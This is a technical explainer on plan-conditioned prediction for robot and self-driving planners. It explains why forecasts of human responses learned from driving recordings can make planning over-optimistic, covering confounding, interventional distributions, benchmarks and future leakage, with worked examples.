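# Over-optimistic robot planning with predictions of how people will respond

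## How a robot predicts people's responses to its own plan

A self-driving car merging into a dense lane needs to predict how the drivers in that lane will move, which depends partly on what the car does. The same is true of a robot that shares a corridor or a workbench with people. Engineers have therefore built learned models that take in a candidate plan, meaning a future trajectory the robot is considering, and predict how people would move if the robot followed it. This is called plan-conditioned prediction. In research on driving, it is called ego-conditioned prediction or conditional behavior prediction, where "ego" means the robot's own vehicle. A planner can run such a model on dozens of candidate plans and choose the one with the best predicted outcome. Sometimes the chosen plan looks safe only because the model wrongly predicts that people will give way, which makes the planning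 over-optimistic.

### The frozen robot

In the older approach, called predict-then-plan, the robot first forecasts what people will do and then plans around that fixed forecast. Suppose the cars in the target lane leave gaps of 8 metres and the merging car needs 12. A forecast made without the merging car's plan will typically have everyone keeping their current speed and gaps. Every trajectory into the lane then overlaps with another car's predicted position, so the planner selects waiting, and it gets the same result when it repeats the calculation a second later. The car can sit at the end of the ramp until the traffic thins. A human driver would edge over, and someone behind would slow down to open the gap.

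Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described the same problem in pedestrian crowds as the "freezing robot" problem. Past a certain level of crowding, the planner rates every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours. Trautman and Krause argued that more precise forecasts of each pedestrian's movement would not solve this. Other researchers had mostly blamed uncertainty, because the range of positions forecast for each pedestrian widens over time, and a few wide forecasts soon cover the whole floor.

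*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) gives the full argument. If the planner knows exactly where each pedestrian will walk, the expected cost of a robot path reduces to the cost of fitting it into the space the pedestrians' fixed paths leave free. As more people occupy the same floor, that space shrinks, the cost of even the best path rises, and at some density no acceptable path remains. Restoring the uncertainty only spreads the pedestrians' predicted positions over more of the floor. A few people walking shoulder to shoulder are enough to force the robot into a long detour, even if they would have let it through. In one cafeteria run, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

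People can cross crowded rooms because they adjust to one another. Trautman built that mutual adjustment into a planner and compared it with other planners in 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall. A planner without it behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative version, so ignoring people's responses made the robot less safe as well as slower.

The thesis also considers the most direct fix, which is to forecast the crowd conditional on the robot's path, and rejects it. Trautman wrote that such a forecast assumes that everyone will "give way" and that the robot can control the crowd, which would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. He preferred to treat the robot as one more member of the crowd. Plan-conditioned prediction is the approach he rejected, except that engineers now learn people's responses from data instead of assuming them. A learned model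 can forecast that some drivers won't yield. Whether it avoids Trautman's objection depends on how accurately it predicts responses to the particular plans the robot evaluates.

### The planning loop

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, built a planner that begins by generating 10 to 30 candidate plans. It combines ten target speeds, from a full stop to the speed limit, with up to three lateral targets (keep the lane, change left, change right), then connects the car's present state to each resulting target with a smooth curve over five seconds.

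A neural network then takes in the map, the recent tracks of the surrounding road users and one candidate plan. It outputs three possible joint futures for those road users, each with a probability. The forecasts change with the plan. At an intersection without signals, the network predicted that a crossing car would go first if the plan was to yield, and that it would yield if the plan was to go.

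Next the planner scores each plan by adding up penalties for straying from the speed limit, for hard acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), for following too closely or passing too near, and for every moment when the car's outline overlaps another vehicle's forecast position. Huang and colleagues learned the weights of these penalties from human driving, by finding the weights that made the recorded driver's choice the most probable of the candidates.

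After the planner chooses the plan with the best score, a controller carries out only the first part of it, and the vehicle then repeats the whole calculation with new observations. Control engineers call this receding horizon control. It gives some protection against a bad forecast, because if a driver fails to yield, the next calculation takes that into account. It gives less protection if the robot's car is already halfway into the lane.

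In symbols, let x be the scene so far, r a candidate plan, h the future motion of the other people, and C(r, h) the cost of the two together. The planner's task is to

choose the r that minimizes E[ C(r, h) ], with h drawn from p(h | r, x).

Here p(h | r, x) is the model's forecast given the plan, and E is the average over the forecast futures, weighted by their probabilities. With three futures, the average is p₁C(r, h₁) + p₂C(r, h₂) + p₃C(r, h₃). Predict-then-plan minimizes the same average but draws h from p(h | x), so it uses one forecast for every plan. The x is usually omitted, leaving p(h | r).

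An example with invented numbers shows how the forecast can change the robot's decision. Suppose a robot car assigns a penalty of 5 to waiting, 1 to merging if the driver behind yields, and 100 to merging if the driver doesn't. With a fixed forecast in which the driver never yields, merging has an expected penalty of 100, so the car waits. With a plan-conditioned forecast that gives the driver a 98% chance of yielding, the expected penalty is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.98, so the car merges. Waiting becomes the better choice when the chance of not yielding exceeds about 4%. If the true chance were 20%, merging would have an average penalty of 20.8, more than four times that of waiting, and the calculation would not reveal the error.

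### Training on what drivers did

Engineers can't record how people respond to plans that were never carried out, so they use ordinary recordings of driving and treat what a driver did next as though it had been a plan.

In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) at the self-driving company Waymo trained a network on 19 million scenarios, equal to 18 years of continuous driving. In each scenario, they picked one vehicle at random as the "query" car and gave the network its true future trajectory. The network used this trajectory and 2 seconds of history to forecast the other cars' movements over the next 15 seconds. Training raised the probability it assigned to what those cars actually did. The researchers left the query blank for 5% of the samples so that the same network could also make an unconditioned prediction,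 a forecast that doesn't use the query car's future.

The main error measure took the average distance of each of a car's six most probable forecast trajectories from its real path, and weighted these distances by the forecast probabilities. Over more than 8 million pairs of cars, supplying the query car's future cut this error by about 10%, from 3.486 to 3.142. A more lenient measure, which counts only the closest of the six trajectories, fell by just 3%, from 1.207 to 1.170. So the extra input seems to have helped mostly by shifting probability among futures the model could already produce, for example from "crosses the intersection" to "yields". Huang and colleagues also found an improvement of roughly 10% with their own network on a public dataset.

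Both groups measured accuracy on trajectories that drivers chose. Each recorded scene shows only one trajectory for the logged driver, whose path stands in for the robot's plan, and what the others did around it. A planner submits 10 to 30 plans for the same scene, and at most a few of them resemble the recorded one. The recording doesn't show what people would have done in response to the rest, so predictions for those plans can't be scored. The logged driver also chose in view of the traffic, so a recorded merge is partly a sign that a gap was already opening. When a robot merges on its own schedule, a gap may not be opening.

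Huang and colleagues concede that a recording cannot show exactly how people in one scene would have reacted to a different plan. They rely on the network to generalize from thousands of scenes in which drivers in similar positions did different things, so that it can apply responses from one scene to another. This is a reasonable hope for plans that drivers often follow, such as slowing down behind a bus, but much less so for plans that careful drivers avoid. In a case they show, some candidate plans differed so much from the training data that the forecast cars did not react at all and drove into the robot's path.

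If a robot wrongly predicts that someone won't yield, its planner will probably discard the plan, because a predicted collision carries a high penalty. But wrongly predicting that someone will yield lowers the plan's penalty, so this error doesn't lead the planner to discard it.

Tolstaya and colleagues noted that their model cannot separate correlation from causation. They suggested computing the probability of any trajectory under the model before using it as a query, to judge whether the model's forecasts for it are likely to be accurate. In a planner, this check would mean treating a forecast with suspicion when few drivers would follow the plan behind it.

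### Testing on recordings and in simulation

The error figures above come from open-loop testing, in which the recording plays on unchanged whatever the model outputs. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car and the scene responds to its actions. Only a closed-loop test can reveal that a merge depended on another driver yielding, and only if the simulated drivers behave enough like real ones. Huang and colleagues tested their planner open-loop, measuring how closely its choices matched human driving. Open-loop testing is widespread. In *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, a survey of the field, Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) complain that existing benchmarks score forecasts open-loop and in isolation, and that a better forecast does not necessarily make a better driving system.

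Much of the closed-loop evidence on planning comes from nuPlan, a simulation benchmark that starts each test from a moment in a real recording. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes the benchmark's data as 1,282 hours of manual driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The benchmark has one open-loop task and two closed-loop tasks. In the non-reactive closed-loop task, other road users repeat their recorded motion, which can cause unrealistic crashes. *NuPlan* (2021), the paper that introduced the benchmark, notes that a replayed car will drive straight into a test car that is not where the original car was. In the reactive task, other vehicles respond to the test car, but pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording.

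A closed-loop score rewards progress, comfort, keeping to the speed limit and keeping a required time margin before any projected collision (time-to-collision compliance). An at-fault crash with another vehicle usually reduces the scenario's score to zero.

The reactive vehicles follow the intelligent driver model (IDM), a formula that Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (2000), devised to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It sets a car's acceleration as

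dv/dt = a [ 1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (d / s)² ],

where v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed its driver would like, a the maximum acceleration, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and d the gap that the driver wants to keep. The exponent δ, which Treiber and colleagues set to 4, governs how acceleration tails off as the car nears v₀. On an empty road the last term vanishes and the car speeds up to v₀. When s falls below d, the last term exceeds 1 and the car brakes. The desired gap d grows with speed, and grows further if the car is closing in on the one ahead. Treiber and colleagues designed the formula for a single lane and made it free of collisions, and an IDM car accordingly pays no attention to a neighbour in the next lane but always brakes for one that has moved in front of it.

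Ordinary nuPlan driving needs very little prediction. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) introduced PDM-Closed, a predict-then-plan planner that assumes everyone will keep their present velocity. It scores 15 variations on following the lane against that one forecast and takes the best. It reached 92 out of 100 in reactive simulation, well ahead of the learned planners, and a hybrid built around it won the 2023 nuPlan challenge. Dauner and colleagues also found that open-loop scores tended to fall as closed-loop scores rose. Their planner that best imitated human trajectories scored 86 open-loop but only 54 in reactive simulation, where its small errors accumulated until it left the road.

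A benchmark that lane-following can nearly solve is a poor test of merging, so Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, built interPlan, which adds obstacles, jaywalkers and new destinations to nuPlan scenes. Thirty of its 80 scenarios require lane changes, in light, medium or heavy traffic. Some of the surrounding cars are ordinary IDM cars, which brake as soon as the test car enters their lane, and others are "assertive" and react only once it has merged completely. PDM-Closed fell to 42 overall, still the best score among the existing planners. It cannot change lanes, so in the lane-change scenarios it never reached the target lane, though it had no collisions. A rule-based planner that does change lanes reached its target 52% of the time and avoided collisions in only 80% of runs.

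interPlan is still in use, and *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) extends it with 80 further rare but dangerous scenarios. Its simulated drivers have their critics, though, as do nuPlan's: Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced the IDM cars with learned ones on the ground that IDM lacks the variety of human behavior.

### How the forecast becomes too favorable

Over-optimistic planning occurs when a plan scores best only because the model predicts a response that people would not give. In the merging example, the model predicts a 2% chance that the driver behind will refuse to yield, so the car pulls out, but the true chance is 20%. This error can have four causes. The model may have learned what tends to accompany a merge in recordings, while the planner needs a prediction of what a merge would cause. A search over many candidate plans tends to select one whose forecast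 errs in the robot's favor, even if the model is accurate on average. Some planners optimize other people's motion together with the robot's, as if the robot could choose their responses. Finally, nearly all the dangerous encounters in the training data may have ended safely because someone braked in time, so the model predicts that someone always will.

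## Why observing a plan differs from carrying it out

A robot car waits on a side road while a human driver approaches along the main road. During the first second, the main-road driver slows with probability 0.3 and otherwise keeps going. During the next second, the side-road car either enters the junction or stays put. Suppose engineers have 1,000 recordings of this encounter with ordinary drivers in the side-road car. These drivers looked before they moved, entering with probability 0.9 if the main-road driver had slowed and 0.05 if not. With these invented numbers, the recordings divide as follows.

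| | Side-road driver enters | Side-road driver waits | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human slows | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Human keeps going | 35 | 665 | 700 |
| Total | 305 | 695 | 1,000 |

The human had slowed in 270 of the 305 recorded entries, or 89%. A network that learns to forecast the human from the side-road car's trajectory will reproduce this figure, which is correct for the recordings. But a robot that has already decided to enter will do so whatever the human does, so the human will have slowed only 30% of the time. In the recordings, an entry is a sign that the human slowed a second earlier, but the robot can't cause that earlier slowing by entering.

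The 89% comes from the observational distribution, p(h | r), which describes how people moved in recordings where a driver followed trajectory r. The 30% comes from the interventional distribution, p(h | do(r)), which describes how people would move if the robot followed r regardless of what they did. The do() notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A planner needs the interventional distribution, but a network trained on recordings with the driver's whole trajectory as an input learns the observational one.

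The forecast gets worse when the recorded drivers are more careful. In the earlier merging example, the penalties were 5 for waiting, 1 for entering when the human yields, and 100 for entering when the human doesn't. With a forecast 89% chance that the human yields, entering has an expected penalty of 12.4, so the robot waits. If the recorded drivers had entered only once in every 200 times that the human kept going, a tenth as often as before, the forecast would rise to 98.7%. The expected penalty for entering would then fall to 2.3, and the robot would enter. The true expected penalty for entering is 70.3 in both cases.

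The example so far assumes that the human does not react to the other car's entry. Suppose instead that a human who kept going brakes in time with probability 0.6 once the other car pulls out. A good forecast should include this reaction, because it is a real effect of the plan. The human then gives way, early or late, in 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72% of the robot's entries. Among recorded entries the share is 0.885 + 0.115 × 0.6, or about 95%. A forecast based on recorded entries therefore puts the chance of a dangerous encounter below 5%, when the true chance is 28%. A forecast made without the plan underestimates how often the human gives way. The share over all 1,000 recordings is only 32%, because the recorded drivers so rarely pulled out in front of someone who kept going.

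It also matters whether the robot can still brake. If it watches the human for the first second and enters only when the human slows, it is doing roughly what the recorded drivers did. The high figure then fairly describes its entries, but it doesn't show how seldom the robot will get to enter. Suppose instead that the robot starts rolling forward, can always stop in time, and incurs a penalty of 8 for an aborted entry, because it brakes hard and has to wait anyway. If the human doesn't react, starting has a true expected penalty of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 8 = 5.9, which is worse than waiting. With the 89% forecast, the planner calculates an expected penalty of 1.8, so the robot starts. It then has to brake hard in seven attempts out of ten, though nobody gets hurt.

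### The general result

Let h₁, h₂, … be the human's moves and r₁, r₂, … those of the logged driver. Let pastₜ stand for the initial scene plus everything both have done before step t. Assume that neither can respond to the other within a single step. Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023), in *MotionLM*, make this assumption in a forecasting model built at Waymo. It uses half-second steps, and a driver generally needs at least that long to come off the accelerator after the car ahead brakes. The probability of a whole recorded encounter is then

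p(h, r) = ∏ₜ p(hₜ | pastₜ) × ∏ₜ p(rₜ | pastₜ).

One product describes how the human behaves and the other how the logged driver behaves. The split also holds when the two take turns instead of moving simultaneously. Zheng and de Veciana (2019), in *Modeling and Optimization of Human-Machine Interaction Processes via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, obtain the same two factors for a person and a machine in that case, except that the person's factor includes the machine's latest move.

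To get the observational distribution, hold r fixed and divide by its overall probability:

p(h | r) = ∏ₜ p(hₜ | pastₜ) × ∏ₜ p(rₜ | pastₜ) / p(r).

When a robot carries out the plan, its moves come from the plan and not from the situation. The product that described the logged driver therefore drops out:

p(h | do(r)) = ∏ₜ p(hₜ | pastₜ).

The human still reacts to the robot here, because pastₜ contains every move the robot has made so far.

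Write w(h) for the product that dropped out. It is the probability that the logged driver would have made every move in the plan if the human had behaved as in h. Comparing the two formulas gives

p(h | r) = p(h | do(r)) × w(h) / w̄,

where w̄ is the average of w(h) over the futures that the plan would really produce. So a network that learns from recordings multiplies the probability of each future by the logged driver's relative willingness to follow the plan in it. Futures in which a driver would have dared to go gain probability at the expense of the rest. At the junction, w is 0.9 if the human slows and 0.05 if not, with an average of 0.305, so the probability of slowing goes from 0.3 to 0.3 × 0.9 / 0.305 = 0.885. If the logged driver had ignored the human altogether, w would be the same for every future and the two distributions would agree.

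The error in a plan's expected cost follows from the same algebra. The forecast cost minus the true cost equals

Cov( C(r, h), w(h) ) / w̄,

with the covariance taken over the futures that the plan would really produce. Careful drivers are less willing to follow a plan in futures where it would end badly. Cost and willingness therefore move in opposite directions, the covariance is negative, and the plan looks cheaper than it is. For cautious plans the sign can flip. People brake hard mostly when somebody has cut in, so a forecast conditioned on hard braking will contain a lot of cutting in, and braking will look more dangerous than it is. For a planner that is choosing between pressing on and braking, both errors favor pressing on.

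The error can grow with the length of the plan. A five-second plan in steps of 0.2 seconds has 25 factors in w. Suppose the logged driver would have been 10% less likely to make each move in one future than in another. The first future then gets 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, of the weight it should have relative to the second.

Seff and colleagues describe a self-driving car stopped behind another car. The self-driving car's planner considers driving forward into the space the other car occupies. In recordings, a driver in that position moves forward because the car ahead has already moved. A forecast that treats the whole plan as evidence can therefore predict that the car ahead will move out of the way, which makes the plan look safe. If the self-driving car carries out the plan while the other car is still stopped, it will hit that car.

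Testing on recordings does not expose the mistake. Recorded futures follow p(h | r), so a perfect model of p(h | r) will on average match them better than a perfect model of p(h | do(r)) does, as Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) point out in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*. Some of the roughly 10% improvements that Tolstaya's and Huang's groups measured may therefore come from predicting reactions better, and some may come from using the logged driver's later moves as clues to what other people had already done. A robot's plan contains no such clues. Planners of this form are still appearing. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) describes one whose forecast is written as conditional on the entire planned trajectory. Whether that forecast is biased depends on how the network uses the later part of the plan, which can't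 be determined from the notation alone.

### Two simulated cars

Tang and colleagues built a simulation in which they could compute both distributions. Two cars start 15 metres from the point where their paths cross, the human's moving at 8 m/s and the robot's at 5 m/s. Both cars ordinarily follow the intelligent driver model, with an added rule for who goes first. Every 0.2 seconds, the car that would reach the crossing point sooner at its current speed gets the right of way and drives as if the road were empty. The other car treats the crossing point as an obstacle and slows for it. Both have a target speed of 10 m/s and a normal maximum acceleration of 1 m/s². Random accelerations with a standard deviation of 4 m/s² make every run different.

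At their initial speeds, the human would reach the crossing point in 1.9 seconds and the robot's car in 3, so the human has the right of way and the robot's car would normally yield. In the plan under test, the robot's car instead accelerates at 5 m/s² until it reaches 10 m/s, which brings it to the crossing point after about 1.8 seconds. A human who held 8 m/s would get there at almost the same moment.

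Tang and colleagues estimated the conditional forecast with likelihood weighting, a sampling method. They made the robot's car follow the plan, let the human's car respond, and weighted each run by w(h) from the derivation above, the probability that a normally driven car would have made the planned moves. To estimate the effect of carrying out the plan, they also made the robot's car follow it, but counted every run equally. The histograms come from 10,000 trials.

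In the conditional forecast, the human always yielded and the cars never collided. When the robot's car carried out the plan, the human sometimes did not yield, and some runs ended in collisions. The humans who yielded began braking much later than forecast.

The weighting is so lopsided because of the parameters. Under the formula, a car travelling at 10 m/s, 7.5 metres from the crossing point, would hold its speed if it had the right of way and brake at about 10 m/s² if it didn't. Given the size of the random accelerations, a car without the right of way is about 26 times less likely to hold its speed for the next 0.2 seconds than one with it, and the ratio grows as the car gets closer. Nearly all the weight therefore goes to runs in which the human's car happened to slow early and lost its priority.

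Tang and colleagues describe the conditional forecast as showing how the human would drive if somebody had told them the robot's plan in advance. This description helps explain the timing, because the forecast human slows before there is anything to react to. It is a less reliable guide to human psychology, since a real driver who learned of the plan might speed up to get through first. The forecast human yields because the weighting has removed the runs in which humans did not yield.

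The simulation covers one set of starting conditions, and Tang and colleagues give histograms rather than a collision rate. The robot's car also had to follow its plan for the full two seconds. A planner that recalculates several times a second could have avoided some of the collisions. The gap could be much smaller on real roads, although Tang and colleagues found signs of the same effect in a network trained on real driving.

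### Signals that the logged driver saw and the model does not

One fix is to forecast one step at a time, using only the moves the robot has already made. This removes the error at the junction. Before the robot has entered, the forecast chance that the human slows is 30% under every plan, and multiplying the one-step forecasts gives p(h | do(r)). The fix works only if nothing outside the recorded history influenced both the logged driver and the other people.

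*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, proves the one-step version of this condition. What happens next depends on the history, the action, and usually unmeasured factors such as an object's mass. An observational forecast averages over the values of these factors that are likely given the history and the action, while an interventional forecast averages over those that are likely given the history alone. If whoever controlled the robot chose the action from the recorded history, perhaps with some independent randomness, the action carries no further information about the unmeasured factors, so the two averages are the same for every action that has examples in the data. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) concludes that an ordinary action-conditioned model can then learn the right distribution "without any causal machinery", given enough data.

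A human driver's choices rarely meet this condition, because the driver may have seen a nod, made eye contact, or noticed in the mirror a gap outside the sensors' range. In a variant of the junction example, the human nods with probability 0.3 instead of slowing, and the sensors miss the nod. The logged drivers enter with probability 0.9 after a nod and 0.05 without one. Once the other car enters, a human who nodded lets it through with probability 0.95, and one who didn't nod does so with probability 0.1. In the recordings, 89% of entries followed a nod, so a one-step forecast made right after an entry gives a 0.885 × 0.95 + 0.115 × 0.1 = 85% chance of being let through. The robot enters without having seen whether the human nodded, so its real chance is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 36%. Hiding the later part of the plan from the network doesn't help, because the misleading evidence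 is a move the robot has already made.

In symbols, let u be the hidden signal. The one-step observational forecast is

p(hₜ₊₁ | pastₜ, rₜ) = Σᵤ p(hₜ₊₁ | pastₜ, rₜ, u) × p(u | pastₜ, rₜ),

and the interventional forecast replaces the last factor with p(u | pastₜ), where the robot's own past moves also count as interventions. Statisticians call a variable such as u a confounder.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) gives a simple example. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the one with the prize. A model that learns from the expert's choices, without seeing what the expert knew, assigns probability 1 to finding the prize in whichever box is opened. That is correct when the expert chooses, but when the model picks a box at random, it still predicts the prize with certainty and is wrong half the time.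 If the model treats its own choice as an intervention, it assigns the correct probability of 1/2.

Ortega and colleagues call such errors self-delusions, and they can compound over several steps. Suppose logged drivers edged forward with probability 0.9 if they had seen a nod and 0.3 if they hadn't. A robot starts with the base rate, a 30% chance of a nod, and edges forward once. A network that treats this move as evidence raises its estimate to 56%. The estimate rises to 79% after a second move and 92% after a third, though the human has done nothing. The robot's own moves are not evidence of a nod, though the human's response to them can be.

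Driving offers many candidates for u. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) uses highway recordings made by drones. These capture each car's position and speed but not the tail lights of the car in front, which the driver behind could see. In *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022), the missing signal is a car horn, which a driver hears but a purely visual dataset lacks. Both papers are about copying the driver rather than forecasting other people, but a brake light or a horn also precedes changes in how the surrounding traffic moves.

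Such signals were rare in the 701 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles that Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020) observed in Leeds, Munich and Athens for *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*. Across the six sites, about 4% of drivers made a hand gesture, and fewer than 1% honked or flashed their lights. Pedestrians mostly relied on a vehicle's speed, distance and braking, which a robot's sensors do record. This suggests that hidden gestures bias only a small share of ordinary encounters. But the sites had speed limits of about 50 km/h, and Lee and colleagues expect more signaling at low speeds and in deadlocks, where a robot most needs to predict how people will respond to its plan.

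Eye contact is harder to rule out. Lee and colleagues dropped it from their checklist because observers could not reliably tell when it happened, though 27% of the pedestrians they questioned said they had used it. *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival of fully autonomous vehicles* reviews research in which 84% of pedestrians at one zebra crossing said they tried to make eye contact. In another experiment, drivers approached a crossing faster and braked less gradually when the pedestrian had not made eye contact. If drivers read a pedestrian's gaze as a wish to cross, recorded fast approaches will tend to involve pedestrians who weren't about to step out. A network without access to gaze could learn that pedestrians stay on the kerb when a car comes fast, and a planner could then choose to approach fast because it expects them to wait.

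Missing information does not always cause this bias. A pedestrian's private intention affects what the pedestrian does next, but if the logged driver couldn't detect it either, it had no influence on the driver's choice. The forecast is then uncertain but not biased. Yang and colleagues stress this difference between partial observability and confounding. However, noise that is hidden from everyone can still confound the data if it acts on both parties directly. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes such noise from variables that only the expert sees. For example, a patch of ice that nobody noticed could alter the recorded trajectories of two cars at once, and the network may model one car's slide as a response to the other's.

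Whether a model can safely learn from driving recordings therefore depends on who was driving. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives the example of a boat steered by an autopilot that uses the same camera as the model, with some random variation added. Those recordings are safe to learn from. A skipper, however, feels the current and steers against it, so the steering carries information about the current, and the model can confuse the effect of the rudder with the effect of the water. Most public driving data, such as the nuPlan recordings of manual driving, resemble the skipper's. The paper also notes that recordings alone cannot confirm that the logged actions depended only on what the model sees.

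Yang and colleagues list several remedies. Engineers can record the extra signals, find measurable stand-ins for them, model the hidden variable explicitly, or randomize some of the robot's actions. Randomizing is the cleanest because a random action doesn't depend on whether someone nodded, but few people would accept a car that enters junctions at random. Better sensors are a more realistic hope. Ortega and colleagues observe that the delusion shrinks when the observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden variable. For example, a camera that reliably detects a nod makes it part of the recorded history.

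The same condition applies to driving world models, which generate the future scene, often as video, from the present scene and a planned trajectory. Feeding in a trajectory that nobody chose does not by itself reveal how people would have responded to it. Developers often describe these models as predicting what would have happened had the car driven differently. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) separate that question from the planner's. Answering it for a recorded episode requires evidence of how the episode actually went on, such as a red car that later came out of a side street. A planner has no such evidence, because nothing has happened yet. It needs p(h | do(r)), and they note that a trained world model supplies this interventional forecast only if the logged action carried no information about the world beyond the recorded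 history. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes the same point about planning at a left turn, where waiting, creeping and accelerating each change how other people respond.

### "Causal confusion" in imitation learning

The term "causal confusion" usually refers to a different problem. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies behavioral cloning, in which a network learns to copy what an expert did in each situation. In the paper's main example, a network learns to drive from camera images that include a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only when the network brakes, so the network has no cue to start braking. A network trained on the same images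 with the dashboard masked out attends to pedestrians instead and drives well.

They tested the idea by adding the expert's previous action to the input in several simple control tasks and Atari games. The imitators then needed many more demonstrations to reach the same performance, or never reached it. The researchers also cite another group's driving results in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network given the car's recent path predicted held-out expert actions better than one without it. But when it drove the car itself, it went little more than half as far and averaged nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), though the counts varied widely.

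Both problems can make a network look better on recordings and perform worse when it is in control, but they concern different predictions. A cloning network predicts the driver's own action from the scene, and it errs by relying on the wrong input. Its correct target is p(a | do(x)), where a is the action the expert would take if someone altered the scene x. A plan-conditioned predictor forecasts other people's behavior h from the robot's trajectory r, and its target is p(h | do(r)). It can go wrong even when it has learned every reason the logged driver had for braking. Later work has mostly kept to the cloning sense. For example, *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) induces the problem by placing six irrelevant cubes in a robot arm's training scenes, and the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes it as misidentifying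 the true causes of an expert's actions.

The two problems also need different fixes. De Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of the inputs, then find out which inputs to ignore by querying the expert or letting the network act. Masking the dashboard fixes the brake-light problem because it removes an input the network should ignore. Ignoring inputs can't fix the case of the missed nod, because the network is missing an input it needs.

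## Predictors that cannot see the robot's future

In the junction example, the human slows or keeps going during the first second, and the side-road car enters or waits during the next one. The robot does the same thing in the first second whether it plans to enter or wait, so the forecast of the human's motion in that second should be the same for both plans. But a network trained on the recordings with the robot's whole trajectory as an input forecasts that the human slows with probability 89% if the plan is to enter and 4% (30 of 695 recordings) if the plan is to wait. This use of later robot states to predict people's earlier motion is called future leakage.

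In the formula for the interventional distribution, people's motion can depend on the robot's earlier moves but not on its later ones. An engineer can build this restriction into a network and can also test whether a finished network satisfies it.

### How the whole plan reaches the first step

*Rethinking Closed-loop Planning Framework for Imitation-based Model Integrating Prediction and Planning* (2024) distinguishes two ways of feeding the robot's plan into a network. In early fusion, the network encodes the whole plan and combines the result with its encoding of the surrounding road users. Unless the designer prevents it, this lets the predicted motion at each moment depend on later parts of the robot's plan. In late fusion, the network generates everyone's motion step by step, with the robot's motion fixed to the plan.

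Trajectron++, a forecasting network that Salzmann and colleagues published in 2020, does some of each. It starts by drawing a latent variable, a code that stands for a broad type of outcome, such as yielding or going first. A decoder then turns the code into positions, one time step after another. Tang and colleagues traced three routes by which the robot's future enters this process:

- The decoder receives the robot's states one at a time, as it reaches each step. This is harmless, because people in the forecast react to the robot's motion as it unfolds.
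- During training, an extra encoder receives a summary of the robot's whole trajectory, together with what the other people really did, and works out which code fits the recording. This is harmless too, since the network doesn't use that encoder when it makes forecasts.
- At run time, the same kind of summary sets the probabilities of the codes. This is the leak. The code influences every decoded position, including the first, so a merge planned for the fifth second can make it more probable that somebody brakes in the first.

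The remedy was to mask the third route, so that the summary no longer affected the choice of code. The decoder still received the robot's states step by step, and people in the forecast could still react to them.

### Measuring the leak

Tang and colleagues used Shapley values to measure how much the original network relied on the leak. Shapley values are a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Each member receives the average of what they add to every possible group of the others. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (2021) had already adapted the method to trajectory forecasting.

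In this case, the "members" were three 2-second segments of the robot's 6-second trajectory, and the "winnings" were the improvement in the forecast of other people's first 2 seconds. The data came from nuScenes, a public set of urban driving recordings. To take a segment away, Tang and colleagues replaced it with samples from a network that forecasts the robot's motion without knowing its plan. If v(S) is the forecast's accuracy when the segments in S are real and the rest are replaced, the value of the middle segment is

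φ₂ = ⅓ [v(2) − v(∅)] + ⅙ [v(1,2) − v(1)] + ⅙ [v(2,3) − v(3)] + ⅓ [v(1,2,3) − v(1,3)].

In a network without leakage, the robot's motion after 2 seconds can't affect a forecast that ends at 2 seconds, so every bracket is zero apart from sampling noise. The table gives the average reduction in final displacement error, which here is the distance in metres between the forecast and real positions at 2 seconds.

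| Segment of the robot's trajectory | Original network | Leak masked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–2 seconds | 0.0332 | 0.0156 |
| 2–4 seconds | 0.0117 | 0.0000 |
| 4–6 seconds | 0.0109 | 0.0000 |

Shapley values add up to the total improvement, so about 40% of the original network's improvement came from robot motion that had not happened yet. Masking also halved the value of the 0–2 second segment. Part of that drop may come from removing leakage within the segment, where the robot's position at 1.9 seconds affected the forecast for 0.5 seconds. The segments are too long to distinguish this leakage from a real reaction.

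The averages are a few centimetres at most, probably because most recorded cars interact little with one another. But the values varied widely between samples, with standard deviations of 7 to 16 centimetres for the original network. Tang and colleagues expect the bias to matter in highly interactive scenes, which are a small part of ordinary traffic but the main reason for using plan-conditioned prediction.

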